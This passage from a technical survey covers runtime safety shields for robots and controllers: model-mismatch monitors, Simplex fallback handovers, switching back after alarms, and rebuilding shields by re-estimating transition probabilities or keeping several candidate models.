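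DEXTER+C had an average detection delay of 132 steps, compared with 46 for DEXTER. Part of the difference probably comes from its stricter threshold, which Mittag and colleagues based on the highest accumulated score in each clean run.

Betting against a network's output probabilities would bound false alarms over any length of time, but like any test of a single learned model, it would eventually raise an alarm over harmless errors. Betting on how often errors exceed a fixed conformal radius avoids this problem.

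### Latent prediction error in world models

A world model for camera images usually has one network, the encoder, that compresses each image into a short list of numbers called the latent state, and another that predicts how these numbers change after an action. The score in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) is the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder infers from the new image.

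The safety filter feeds the model's prediction errors into adaptive conformal inference, which sets a radius around the next predicted state. It then searches within that radius for the latent state with the lowest learned safety value and switches to a backup policy if that value is at or below a threshold. When the predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the lowest value is close to that of the predicted state. As errors grow, the radius widens and the filter assumes a less safe state.

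The radius has an upper limit because a very large one would include latent states that don't correspond to any physical situation. Cao and Bansal set this limit from clean runs. In their main simulation, they took the 90th percentile of the errors within each of 100 runs and then the 95th percentile of those values.

They compared the filter with three others. LatentSafe uses the ordinary safety value and doesn't adapt. UNISafe treats a state as unsafe when the networks in an ensemble disagree too much about it. ACoFi, from Huriot and colleagues, adapts its threshold to the difference between successive safety values.

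In one test, a simulated car had to steer around obstacles. The world model had learned from 1,500 runs on normal ground, and the test added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car crashed, and a map of the disagreement showed no difference between the inside and outside of the zone. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered, because its safety values came from the same wrong model and remained consistent with each other. The latent prediction error rose sharply at the edge of the zone, and the filter steered the car away in time.

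In a second simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal created mismatches by changing how much time one step of the world model represented and by delaying the camera images. Their filter completed the task more often than the others under these changes and caused far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the task unfinished.

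They also tested the filters on a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The arm replayed recorded movements, half of which had originally failed, for a total of 480 runs across the four filters. When the images were ten steps (two thirds of a second) old, the best competing filter prevented only half as many failures as theirs. Replays are a limited test because the robot doesn't choose new actions after the filter intervenes. Their filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but within the arm's limit of 67.

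Cao and Bansal prove an upper bound, which holds with high probability, on the fraction of steps where the prediction error exceeds the radius. For the simulated arm over 500 steps, the bound is 33% with 95% probability. The proof assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, an assumption that fails if the calibration runs contain no recovery movements. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method reacts to errors after they occur and has no formal safety guarantee.

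The score also depends on what the latent state contains. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that a compact state can be enough to predict rewards yet lack a variable needed to choose between safe actions. If the encoder leaves out a thin cable across the robot's path, neither the predicted nor the inferred state includes the cable, so it adds nothing to the distance between them. The encoder in Cao and Bansal's system also takes the predicted state as an input, so the inferred state isn't fully independent of the prediction it is supposed to check.

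### Unfamiliar states are not always dangerous

UNISafe's results show why novelty is a poor measure of danger. Cao and Bansal suggest that the arm's task involved so many kinds of contact between objects that the ensemble often disagreed during ordinary work. The filter treated the situation as unsafe and kept calling the backup policy until the robot stalled. In the slippery zone, the same kind of score missed a real danger, because the networks agreed about a situation that was about to cause a crash.

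Nasvytis and colleagues distinguish sensory anomalies, which change what the agent observes, from semantic ones, which change how the environment behaves. A smudged lens and a wet floor can produce equally high scores. The smudge makes the shield's estimate of the current state unreliable, while the wet floor makes its predictions wrong for every action, even if its state estimate is perfect.

Searching for the lowest safety value within the radius is one way to connect a prediction error to danger. If the ordinary value is 0.8 and the lowest value within the radius is 0.6, a filter with a threshold of 0.15 lets the robot continue. Near a vase, the ordinary value might be 0.4 and the lowest 0.05, so the same error triggers the backup policy. This works only if the network assigns a low value to a dangerous state within the radius. If it has learned that tilting a vase is harmless, every state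 in the region has a high value, and a larger error does not make the filter more cautious.

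## Handing control to a fallback in time

An alarm protects a robot only if it changes what the robot does. The quickest response is to hand control to a fallback controller, a simple and conservative program that takes over when operators no longer trust the main controller or the model behind its shield. The fallback can act at the next step, while a new shield takes time to compute. But the fallback can keep the robot safe only if the alarm comes early enough.

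### The Simplex architecture

Aircraft already use such handovers. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and neither the cockpit's spoken warnings nor the instructor's radio calls woke him. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

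The standard design for handing over control in time is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered. It has a main controller that performs well but that nobody has proved safe, a fallback controller with a safety proof, and a decision module that switches between them. The proof applies only if the fallback takes over in its recoverable region, the set of states from which it can keep the system safe from then on. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rover whose fallback brakes as hard as it can. A rover moving at speed v with a maximum deceleration of a stops within v²/2a, so the recoverable region contains every state in which the nearest obstacle is further away than that. The decision module switches to the fallback when the main controller's next action could take the system out of this region.

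Proving a fallback safe in advance is hard if it is itself a neural network or solves an optimisation problem at every step. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid this by checking the fallback's plan at runtime:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback builds a sequence of commands that starts with this one and ends in a state where the system can stay safely, such as a standstill.
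3. The decision module checks the whole sequence against a model of the system. If it is safe for every disturbance in the model, the module carries out the first command and stores the rest. Otherwise it carries out the next command of the last sequence that passed.

The system always has a checked plan stored, so it stays safe even if both controllers produce nonsense or the check takes too long. Mehmood and colleagues prove this, assuming the system starts with a safe plan and the check is correct. In one of their simulations, 15 aircraft crossed a circle at the same time. Two collided when neural networks flew them directly, but with the runtime check all stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

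### Where the fallback's proof comes from

A mismatch alarm undermines the proofs that a fallback is safe, because they also rely on a model. Mehmood and colleagues assume that model is accurate and don't consider this a heavy burden, since conventional control theory makes the same assumption. That is reasonable when the suspected fault is in the main controller. For example, ModelPlex can respond to a forbidden action with a safe fallback, as Platzer describes, and the model used to prove the fallback safe still holds. But if the model monitor raised the alarm, that proof may no longer hold either.

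For a handover to succeed, the fallback must therefore be safe under the real dynamics from the state the system is in when the fallback takes effect. Suppose the car with worn brakes is travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres from an obstacle, when the alarm sounds. Under the old model, the car would stop within 33 metres, so the handover looks safe, but the car hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second.

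One way to keep the safety proof valid after the alarm is to design the fallback for a wider range of disturbances than the main shield. If the fallback assumes that braking slows the car by only 3 metres per second every second instead of 6, its assumptions cover the worn brakes, but the car needs 67 metres to stop. The alarm can come at any time, so the car must always have enough clear road for the fallback to stop it. With 40 metres of clear road, its highest safe speed is 15.5 metres per second instead of 21.9, even when the brakes work perfectly. The wider range could also still be too narrow.

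Stopping is an attractive fallback because it relies on fewer assumptions. A parked car or a landed drone can usually stay where it is indefinitely, so the proof only has to cover the way there. The remaining assumptions should differ from those the monitor tests. For example, *Perception Simplex*, which *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) extends, guards a self-driving car's neural network with a classical obstacle detector that uses laser measurements. Geometry guarantees that this detector finds any obstacle above a certain height at a given distance, which gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop. An error in the neural network doesn't affect this proof, but worn brakes do.

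Bansal and colleagues note that a full stop, the only override in the older design, can make the car too cautious even when the neural network is right. Their new version first sends the network the constraint its action violates and requests another action. It overrides the network only if the second action fails too. After a mismatch alarm, however, the constraint itself may be wrong, and their safety theorem assumes that the safety software is operating within its stated limits.

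Handing control to a person is the weakest option on its own, because people need time to react. If a driver takes three seconds, a car at 20 metres per second travels 60 metres before the driver responds, and the F-16's pilot could not react at all. Handing over control works better when the fallback first brings the system into a state that is safe to hold. For a group of fast aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in circles that don't intersect, which gives people time to intervene.

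### Falling before the alarm

At α = 0.05, the monitor testing the exact dry model takes 20 steps to raise an alarm on the wet ledge, and the chance of a fall in that time is about 0.75. Raising α to 0.20 lowers the required wealth from 20 to 5 and cuts the delay to about 10 steps. That is still a full crossing, with a 0.50 chance of a fall, and the chance of a false alarm can now be as high as 0.20.

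These averages overstate how well the monitor works, because its wealth grows quickly when slips come close together, and two slips in a row count as a fall. The monitor can raise an alarm at α = 0.05 during the first crossing without a fall only if the robot slips four times within nine steps, never twice in a row, which has a probability of 2.4%. Over any number of crossings, the alarm comes before the first fall in only about 12% of runs.

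The robot may still be on the ledge when the alarm comes. Wealth rises only when the robot slips, so every alarm comes immediately after a slip, when one more slip would make the robot fall. If five steps remain in either direction, walking on or turning back ends in a fall with probability 0.45. The refuted model gives a probability of 0.125, which is below the shield's limit of 0.20, so a fallback that used this model would start walking. If the robot can't slip while standing, it should stand still and wait for help.

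No choice of α solves this problem, because the robot gathers its evidence where it can fall. If robots first take 20 steps on equally wet but safe ground, 62% get an alarm and take the detour. Half of the other 38% fall, so the chance of a fall on the first crossing drops from 0.50 to about 0.19.

The builders can also make the shield stricter until the robot has collected such evidence. Suppose they start with a limit of 0.15 instead of 0.20 and apply it to the upper end of the interval, where the chance of a fall is 0.17. The shield then blocks the first crossing. The robot walks 60 steps on the floor, and the builders add the results to their log of 150 steps.

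- If the robot slips on 6 of the 60 steps, the upper end of the interval falls to about 0.14. The chance of a fall there is just under 0.15, so the shield permits the crossing.
- If it slips on 18 steps, the upper end rises to about 0.21 and the robot takes the detour.

Under the stricter limit, seven slips on a dry floor would be enough to keep the crossing closed, and the robot would have to walk further. This delays the robot, but the extra walking is on ground where slipping is harmless.

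### Hard switches and graded caution

Simplex hands over control all at once. A system can instead become gradually more cautious as confidence declines, for example by braking earlier or keeping a larger distance. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) adjusts a safety filter's caution according to confidence in the main controller. Every setting of the filter is safe as long as the filter's model is right, so extra caution then only slows the system down. If the model is wrong, no setting is guaranteed to be safe, but a larger margin may still prevent a crash.

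The tests used simulated racing cars. The filter's model assumed a friction coefficient of 1.05, which was correct in the first test. In the second, the real coefficient was 0.6, but the filter stayed the same. Each method drove 60 laps per test.

| Filter | Crashes, friction as modelled | Lap time | Crashes, low friction | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| always cautious | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
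| always permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| varies with confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

The varying filter was as safe as the cautious one and slightly faster. But its confidence score measures how familiar the laser scans look, and the scans don't show friction. Borquez and Fisac explain that confidence dropped at sharp corners because the controller had never trained on them, and that low friction also made the filter's model wrong there. If a familiar corner became slippery, the score would stay high and the filter would remain permissive. The same problem arises with a wet ledge that looks like a dry one. Borquez and Fisac present the results as preliminary and state that their hypothesis depends on unfamiliarity and model error occurring together.

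A monitor's wealth would be a better control signal for this purpose, because it responds to the mismatch itself. Suppose the ledge's shield divides its limit of 0.20 by the current wealth whenever the wealth is above 1. The model gives a crossing a risk of 0.08, so the shield blocks the next crossing once the wealth exceeds 2.5. That takes about 6 steps on the wet ledge, while the chance of ever reaching 2.5 on a dry ledge is at most 40%. For a yes-or-no decision, graded caution is therefore a hard switch with a lower alarm threshold. It is more useful for speeds and distances, where a little evidence can cause a small change.

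Another approach is to decide at every step whether to use the fallback. In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to estimate the risk of each action. If the risk exceeds a threshold, a separately trained safe policy chooses the action instead. In two simulated navigation tasks, a targeted search for failures found 94 violations without this switch and 63 with it in one task, and 86 without it and 57 with it in the other.

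Reducing failures by about a third leaves most of them in place. The search also counted a violation whenever the risk network's estimate exceeded a threshold, so the same network was used both to trigger the fallback and to measure its success. With the switch active, a model checker found no violations in a simplified model of the policy, but the search still found dozens. Operators who relied on the model checker alone would have concluded that the system was safe.

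### Should a refuted model keep its veto?

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) proposes the opposite. Under its method, justified speculative control, a learning agent may choose only actions that the verified model permits while the ModelPlex model monitor passes. If the last transition contradicts the model, the agent may choose any action. Fulton and Platzer argue that the shield forbids an action because of a proof about the model, so once the model is wrong, the proof no longer justifies the prohibition.

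In one version of Fulton and Platzer's approach, the agent earns more reward the closer it comes to satisfying the monitor's conditions again, which draws it back towards situations that the model describes. In a simulated cruise control system, this reduced the number of unsafe states. They call their experiments preliminary, and their safety theorem covers only the case in which the model is accurate.

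The argument is correct about the proof, but a prohibition can be good advice without one. A car with worn brakes needs more room to stop than the old model requires, so everything the model forbade for lack of stopping room is still dangerous, and some of what it permitted is dangerous too. The same is true on the ledge, where the monitor raised its alarm because slips were more common than the model allows. When a model is too optimistic, operators should keep its prohibitions but no longer assume that the actions it permits are safe.

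When the alarm goes off, the agent also has no better information than the shield. It learned on the dry ledge that crossing is quicker than the detour. If the alarm frees it from the shield, it will cross again and fall half the time until it learns otherwise, which is the kind of learning the shield was meant to prevent.

Speculation is easier to justify when the model's error makes the shield's restrictions harmful. Suppose a drone flies between a pylon to the east and a building to the west. The shield's model predicts a strong wind towards the east, so the shield permits only headings that steer west. If the wind has reversed, the permitted headings take the drone into the building, and only forbidden headings are safe. A learned policy that reacts to the drone's actual movement could do better, but so could a fallback that lands or hovers without a wind forecast.

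Which of the two positions is right therefore depends on the direction of the error and on whether a recoverable fallback exists. If one exists, it should take over. If none does, the system has to weigh the old prohibitions against whatever other information is available, and should leave the agent unrestricted only as a last resort.

Fulton and Platzer wrote in 2019 that earlier methods, including their own, offer no formal guarantee once the modelling assumptions fail. Their later method starts with several candidate models, discards any that an observation contradicts, and permits only actions that are safe under all the remaining ones. The guarantee holds if one of the candidates is accurate and some action is always safe under all of them. For the ledge, the builders could include a dry and a wet candidate, and the shield would forbid the crossing until the wet one was ruled out. Ruling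 it out would take a betting test, because both candidates allow the same transitions.

### Recognising danger and choosing a way out

A third possibility is to let a learned model choose the safest action after the alarm. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, tested whether models that recognise danger can make that choice. The experiments used simulated robot arms controlled by neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. An episode counted as unsafe if, for example, the arm pushed a bystander object more than 5 millimetres or used too much force. At each decision, a filter checked the network's first proposed action and, if it looked unsafe, compared 15 more from the same network.

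With an exact copy of the simulator as its model, the filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on the two main families of tasks. Bolla then trained six neural networks to predict whether a movement would be unsafe. They detected unsafe movements fairly well across all situations, with AUCs of 0.778 to 0.864. But the five that received the proposed movement as input ranked the 16 proposals within a single situation barely better than chance, with AUCs of 0.551 to 0.560. The sixth received only the situation, yet its detection AUC was 0.864. The detection AUC therefore mostly measured how dangerous the situation was, which is the same for every proposal.

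Small errors in the model's input also harmed the filter's choice of a safe alternative much sooner than its detection of unsafe proposals. In one set of tasks, with a typical error of 2.35 millimetres in the objects' positions, the AUC for recognising an unsafe first proposal was 0.95, but the share of cases in which the filter then picked a safe alternative fell from 100% to 61%. Chance would give 28%. In another set of tasks, a 10% error in friction, part of the model's dynamics, reduced this share to between 64% and 69%, while a position error of more than 9 millimetres left it at 82%.

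This means a shield's model can be good enough to raise the alarm but not to choose the response. The earlier shield that picks the action with the largest predicted margin when no action passes its check has this weakness.

In about 43% of the cases in which the network's first proposal was unsafe, none of 64 proposals was safe. The filter therefore had two prepared fallback movements, lifting the arm and lifting it away from the nearest bystander object. For the one network Bolla tested this way, a version of the filter that tried only these movements, without ranking the network's other proposals, came within 0.8 points of the full filter's safety rate on one set of tasks and within 3.5 points on the other.

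These results favour a prepared fallback over a clever choice, but the filter used a fallback only if the exact simulator predicted fewer violations, and a robot has no such simulator after a mismatch alarm. The learned models might also improve with better data, since only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions included both safe and unsafe proposals. The filter is currently too slow for real use because it takes 5 to 8 seconds when the first proposal is unsafe, while the robot makes a new decision every quarter of a second.

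### False alarms and switching back

In the original Simplex design, the fallback stays in control permanently once it takes over, so a false alarm affects all later operation. If a robot has 1,000 crossings ahead of it and α = 0.05, an early false alarm would replace almost all of them with detours. If the false-alarm probability is at its 5% limit, that means up to 50 unnecessary detours on average. Operators who see this will be tempted to lower α and accept later alarms.

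Returning control to the main controller reduces this drawback but can cause chattering, in which control passes back and forth every few steps. If control returns as soon as the condition that triggered the fallback no longer holds, the main controller drives the system to the edge of the recoverable region, the fallback pulls it back slightly, and the cycle repeats. Phan and colleagues prevent this with a stricter rule for switching back. One version simulates the main controller for a number of steps and returns control only if it wouldn't trigger the fallback. The other returns control once the system is at least a set distance from the switching boundary. In their experiments, the exact number of steps or distance made little difference.

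They also retrain the main controller while the fallback is in charge, so that it doesn't repeat its mistake. Whether this works depends on the training method. In a test with a simulated pendulum, they replaced dangerous actions with the fallback's during training and trained the controller only on the replacements. Afterwards it proposed dangerous actions in all 1,000 test runs. A controller that was instead penalized for its own dangerous proposals proposed none.

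Neither rule suits a mismatch alarm, because both depend on whether the system is in a safe state, not on whether the model is right. After an alarm on the wet ledge, the robot walks to firm ground, where it is as far from danger as possible. The distance rule would then immediately return control to the main controller. The simulation rule would do the same, because the refuted model still puts the risk of crossing at 0.08. The retraining has the same weakness, since it simulates the outcomes of the main controller's actions and would teach that controller the old dynamics.

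Switching back after a mismatch needs evidence about the environment. The monitor can reverse its bet and test the hypothesis that the slip probability is still 0.166 or more, the level at which a crossing reaches the shield's limit. If it bets on 0.1, each step without a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.08 and each slip multiplies it by 0.60. The shield can permit crossings again when the wealth reaches 20. If the ground is still that slippery, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%. On a floor that has dried to p = 0.1, switching back takes about 170 steps, compared with 20 steps for the original alarm. The large gap between these times also prevents chattering, or rapid switching back and forth.

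With this rule, a false alarm leads to one walk of about 170 steps instead of the loss of all remaining crossings, so the builders can use a more sensitive monitor. But the rule depends on a safe floor that dries at the same rate as the ledge. If nothing safe resembles the ledge, a person has to test the ledge.

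## Rebuilding the shield after an alarm

A fallback controller keeps the system out of danger after an alarm, but it usually does little useful work. To resume normal operation, the operators need a shield whose model fits the environment again. Computing one from a corrected model or specification, which is known as resynthesis, is only one step of a longer procedure:

1. Find the cause. A sensor may be faulty, the dynamics may have changed, or the state may lack a variable that matters.
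2. Decide which data still describe the environment.
3. Correct the model or the specification.
4. Recompute the shield, and check that it permits an acceptable action in the system's current state.
5. Restart the monitor against the new model.
6. Return control to the agent.

The fallback stays in control until the last step. Some of the methods below shorten or avoid this period because their designers prepared the correction before deployment.

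### Finding the cause

All three causes can produce the same alarm. Suppose the robot has been walking on a floor of the same material as the ledge, and the monitor that tests the interval from 0.05 to 0.15 raises its alarm at step 42, after 13 slips. The whole floor may be wet, with a slip probability of p = 0.3. If real slips still occur on 10% of steps and a faulty sensor reports a slip on 22% of the other steps, the reported rate is also 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22 ≈ 0.30. A floor that is half dry, with p = 0.1, and half wet, with p = 0.5, also averages 0.3.

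The sensor is the easiest possible cause of the alarm to test. If it keeps reporting slips while the robot stands still, it is faulty. The transition model is then still right, so the operators should repair the sensor rather than re-estimate the slip probability p, which would make the shield block a safe ledge. A sensor that misses slips is more dangerous, because it hides a real mismatch from the monitor.

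A missing variable leaves a pattern in the errors. If every step has slip probability p = 0.3, a slip is as likely after a slip as after a firm step. On the floor with long wet and dry stretches, a slip follows 43% of slips but only 24% of firm steps. This difference takes 200 steps or more to show up reliably. Operators can find a pattern sooner by sorting the log by any recorded variable, such as position, weather or time of day.

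With a single p of 0.3, the new shield calculates a 0.50 risk of a fall on every ledge and blocks them all. The real risk is 0.86 on a fully wet ledge and 0.08 on a dry one. If the builders add "wet or dry" to the state and the robot can tell which ledges are dry, the shield can permit those.

If the sensor passes its test and the errors show no pattern, a change in the dynamics is the likeliest explanation.

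### Choosing the data

Suppose the dynamics have changed, and the builders add the 42 new steps to their old log of 150 dry steps with 15 slips. The combined slip rate is 28/192 = 0.146. A shield using this rate computes a fall risk of 0.16 and permits the crossing. A shield using the upper end of a 95% interval would still block it, but only because the log is short. With 1,000 dry steps in the log, the upper end would be about 0.15, and the shield would permit the crossing.

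The builders have to drop the old data for every transition that the change may have affected. They can keep the rest, such as data on how fast the battery drains. If the cause is a missing variable, the old log stays useful because it still describes the dry state.

Re-estimating the slip probability p from the 42 steps before the alarm gives a biased result, because the sample ends only when there have been enough slips to trigger the alarm. With the monitor's payoffs of 2 for a slip and 0.824 otherwise, an alarm at step 10 always comes after six slips (60%), one at step 42 after 13 (31%), and one at step 100 after 26 (26%), whatever the true value of p. The estimate therefore depends only on when the alarm came. It is always above 21.9%, so it is too high if p is really 0.2.

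This bias also affects intervals. The usual choice is Hoeffding's interval, which for k slips in n steps is

k/n ± √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The interval contains the true slip probability p with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the number of steps n was fixed in advance. For 13 slips in 42 steps and δ = 0.05, the interval is 0.31 ± 0.21, or about 0.10 to 0.52. If the monitor's alarm determined n, the 95% guarantee no longer holds. For example, after a false alarm at step 10 on a dry floor, the interval runs from 0.17 to 1 and misses the true value of 0.1.

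The simplest solution is to estimate p only from steps taken after the alarm, with the number of steps fixed beforehand. Another is to use an anytime-valid interval, which contains every value of p that a betting monitor has not yet rejected. With the monitor that averages over all alternatives equally, 13 slips in 42 steps give an interval of about 0.13 to 0.54. This interval is valid at the alarm, but it assumes that p was constant over the 42 steps. If the floor got wet partway through, the builders need to estimate when. The last restart of a CUSUM monitor gives a rough estimate, but the steps since that restart always begin and end with a slip, so an estimate of p from them is biased too.

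On the ledge, the bias makes the new shield too cautious. The bias is more harmful when operators want to reopen the ledge. If they keep collecting steps until the interval looks low enough to do so, they will tend to underestimate p. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes software with two rules against this. The component that decides how to weight observations may consider when and where the agent made them, but not their values. The software also never uses the same observation in two control cycles, because each observation influences what the agent does next, so the agent's later state carries some information about it.

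### Re-estimating the transition probabilities

When only the probabilities have changed, the builders can estimate them again and recompute the shield. The new shield should be robust, meaning that it assumes the worst value in the estimated interval. With a slip probability between 0.10 and 0.52, a robust shield uses 0.52, which gives a 0.88 risk of a fall, and blocks the ledge. An optimistic shield uses 0.10, which gives a risk of 0.08, and permits the crossing straight after an alarm about too many slips.

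Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 takes about 740 steps with Hoeffding's formula, which is cautious because it holds for any measurement between 0 and 1. An exact binomial interval would need only about 320. Taking 740 steps on the ledge would mean 74 crossings, about half of which would end in a fall, so the robot has to collect the steps on the floor. If p is really 0.3, more data will not reopen the ledge, but a narrower interval can change other decisions. For a gap only two steps wide, the risk of a fall is p². The shield blocks the gap at p = 0.52, where the risk is 0.27, but permits it at p = 0.35, where the risk is 0.12.

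Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, re-estimate the model continuously instead of waiting for an alarm. Their shield can override a traffic-light controller's commands. For each state and action, it stores a weight α(x) for every possible next state x. After each observation, it multiplies these weights by a discount factor λ and adds 1 to the weight of the state that occurred. The estimated probability of x is its weight divided by the total. In their example, 162 next states each start with a weight of 1 and λ is 0.9. After one observation, the estimate is 1.9/146.8 ≈ 0.013 for the observed state and about 0.006 for each of the others.

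The discount makes old data fade, so nobody has to decide when the environment changed, but it also limits how precise the estimate can become. The traffic experiments used λ = 0.3, which gives the latest observation about 70% of the total weight. On the ledge, this would put the estimated slip probability at 0.7 or more after every slip and at 0.3 or less after every firm step. An interval of ±0.05 would require a λ of about 0.997, and after a change the estimate would then take about 260 steps to move halfway to the new value. A monitor that raises an alarm and prompts the builders to drop the old data avoids this tradeoff between precision and speed.

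In the first traffic experiment, a controller alternated the green light at a crossing every 20 seconds. After 500 seconds, 65% of the arriving cars switched to one road. The software recomputed the shield every 500 seconds, and the adaptive shields reduced the total waiting time by orders of magnitude compared with the controller alone. The second experiment simulated a blockage on part of a highway in Helsinki, and shields at six junctions had a similar effect.

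Some of the shields were slow to intervene at first. To keep the model finite, the software initially treated every queue of three or more cars as three cars, so the model couldn't represent a long queue on one road. Updating the probabilities didn't fix this, but the software also raised the limit whenever a longer queue appeared, which is a simple way to repair the model's state representation.

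Recomputing the shield took 0.22 seconds with up to 10 cars per road in the model and 15 seconds with up to 30. The old shield kept running in the meantime, which was acceptable because a bad decision only made cars wait. The shield minimises a weighted sum of queue imbalance and interventions, and its guarantee doesn't cover accidents. Pranger and colleagues also suggest recomputing only when CUSUM detects a change in the average queue length, but they didn't test this.

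Brorholt and colleagues apply re-estimation to safety. Their agent starts with a list of possible transitions but no probabilities. The software counts transitions while the agent learns, and every 1,000 episodes it estimates the probabilities from the counts and recomputes the shield. They compare three estimators:

- A point estimate, which divides the counts by their total after some smoothing.
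- Hoeffding intervals that all hold at once, with δ divided among all transitions. For the drone with 500 state-action pairs and three outcomes each, δ = 0.1 and a width of ±0.05 would require about 2,060 visits to each pair, or a million moves.
- Linearly updating intervals, which start from a prior range and treat it as worth a set number of observations, here between 5 and 10.

The linear intervals shrink much faster than Hoeffding's. If the prior range is 0 to 1 and counts as ten observations, 13 slips in 42 steps give an interval from 13/52 = 0.25 to 23/52 = 0.44. After 738 steps, the interval is only 0.013 wide, compared with 0.10 for Hoeffding's. But if p is 0.3, an interval that narrow contains it only about 31% of the time. Brorholt and colleagues state that these intervals carry no statistical guarantee for finite data. A monitor that tested such an interval would eventually raise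 a false alarm in most cases.

The experiments used linear intervals by default. In most of the five environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many safety violations during training as a shield given the true probabilities. The robust Hoeffding shield sometimes remained too imprecise to be useful. The best time between updates depended on the environment. The table shows how often the final policy produced an unsafe episode, averaged over 100 runs.

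| Episodes between updates | Avoiding another aircraft | Passing a predator | Avoiding sinkholes | Visiting points near a gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 10.5% | 11.0% | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 1,500 | 7.8% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| 2,000 | 7.0% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 8.2% |

Frequent updates made the policy less safe in the first three environments, probably because a robust shield can't distinguish a dangerous action from one with little data. In the aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early, and the intervals there narrowed. The shield then kept the agent on that route, even though an unexplored one might have been safer. Near the gravity well, frequent updates were perfectly safe, but the agent received almost no reward.

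To counter this, the agent takes a random action on 5% of steps, which may be one the shield blocks. Without these random actions, it stopped exploring once it had found one permitted route, and in two environments it missed better ones. A robot that chose between the ledge and the detour this way would cross the wet ledge on 2.5% of its trips and fall about once in 80 trips. After an alarm, exploration should therefore be limited to places where mistakes do little harm.

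The method also assumes that the environment doesn't change, so it never discards counts. If it were used after a mismatch, it would mix dry and wet data, as in the combined log example, unless the builders reset the affected counts.

### Keeping several verified models

Builders can prepare several candidate models in advance instead of learning a new one after the alarm. Fulton and Platzer's method permits only actions that are safe under every candidate not yet ruled out. Each candidate has a controller with a safety proof, so the system does not have to pause when the software removes one, and each removal makes the shield less restrictive.

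The safety theorem assumes that one candidate model is accurate and that a safe action always exists. Its proof is by induction. No observation can contradict the accurate model, so the software never removes it, and every action the agent takes is therefore safe under that model.

Fulton and Platzer build the set by modifying one model together with its proof. One modification adds an error term to the motion equations and adjusts the controller to allow for it. Another replaces a stationary obstacle with one that moves in a circle.

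In a simulated adaptive cruise control system, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and changed between episodes. The method had no safety violations in 1,000 training episodes. Justified speculative control, which lets the agent act freely once its model is refuted, had 204 more crashes.

A second version of the algorithm also gathers evidence by choosing, with a set probability, an action that would rule out a candidate model. It chooses only from actions that are safe under all the candidates. If every wrong candidate has such an action in every state, only the accurate model remains in the long run. This is a strong condition, and a robot with no safe floor like the ledge wouldn't meet it.

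The rebuilt shield can be unsafe if the true model is not among the candidates. Suppose the dry candidate for the ledge has p = 0.1 and the wet one p = 0.3, and the software removes a candidate when a bet against it reaches a wealth of 20. On a dry floor, a bet on 0.1 removes the wet candidate after about 26 steps, far fewer than the 170 needed to show that p is below 0.166. But if p is really 0.18, the software still eventually removes the wet candidate, because 0.18 is closer to 0.1 than to 0.3 in KL divergence, which determines the bet's long-run growth. The shield then permits the crossing, although the risk of a fall is 0.23.

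If the set contains no accurate model, the software may eventually remove every candidate. The published algorithm would then allow every action, because no model is left to rule any out. The theorem assumes this doesn't happen, but a real system should treat an empty set as an alarm and switch to the fallback.

Permanent removal also causes problems when conditions change again. If the software removes the candidate model for wet conditions on a dry day, it can't restore that model when it rains. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models when the agent starts a new subtask. In their example, a car crosses an intersection and then avoids a pedestrian. Restoring the set is safe only if every state in which one subtask can end is a safe starting state for the next under all the models.

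*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) never permanently removes a candidate model. Its filter uses a control barrier function, which is positive in safe states and may shrink by only a limited fraction at each step, so it never falls below zero. At each step, the filter adds up each candidate's squared prediction errors over a short window and keeps every candidate whose total is within a tolerance η of the smallest. It then chooses the command closest to the main controller's that satisfies the barrier condition for every candidate kept. With η = 0 it keeps only the best-fitting model, and with a very large η it keeps them all. Once the window has moved past a change, data from before the change no longer have any influence.

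The tests used a simulated quadrotor that had to fly through five gates with an unknown extra load while the wind repeatedly reversed. The software compared 11,341 candidates, none of which matched the true conditions exactly, over a window of five steps, or a tenth of a second. The quadrotor reached its goal safely from all 26 starting points, as it did with a filter that knew the true conditions. With three adaptive filters, it succeeded from between 62% and 88% of the starting points. Before each collision with these three, the filter found no command that satisfied its constraints, and the software applied the main controller's command unchanged. A prepared fallback might have prevented some of these collisions. With a filter that allowed for the worst case throughout, the quadrotor never collided but never reached the goal.

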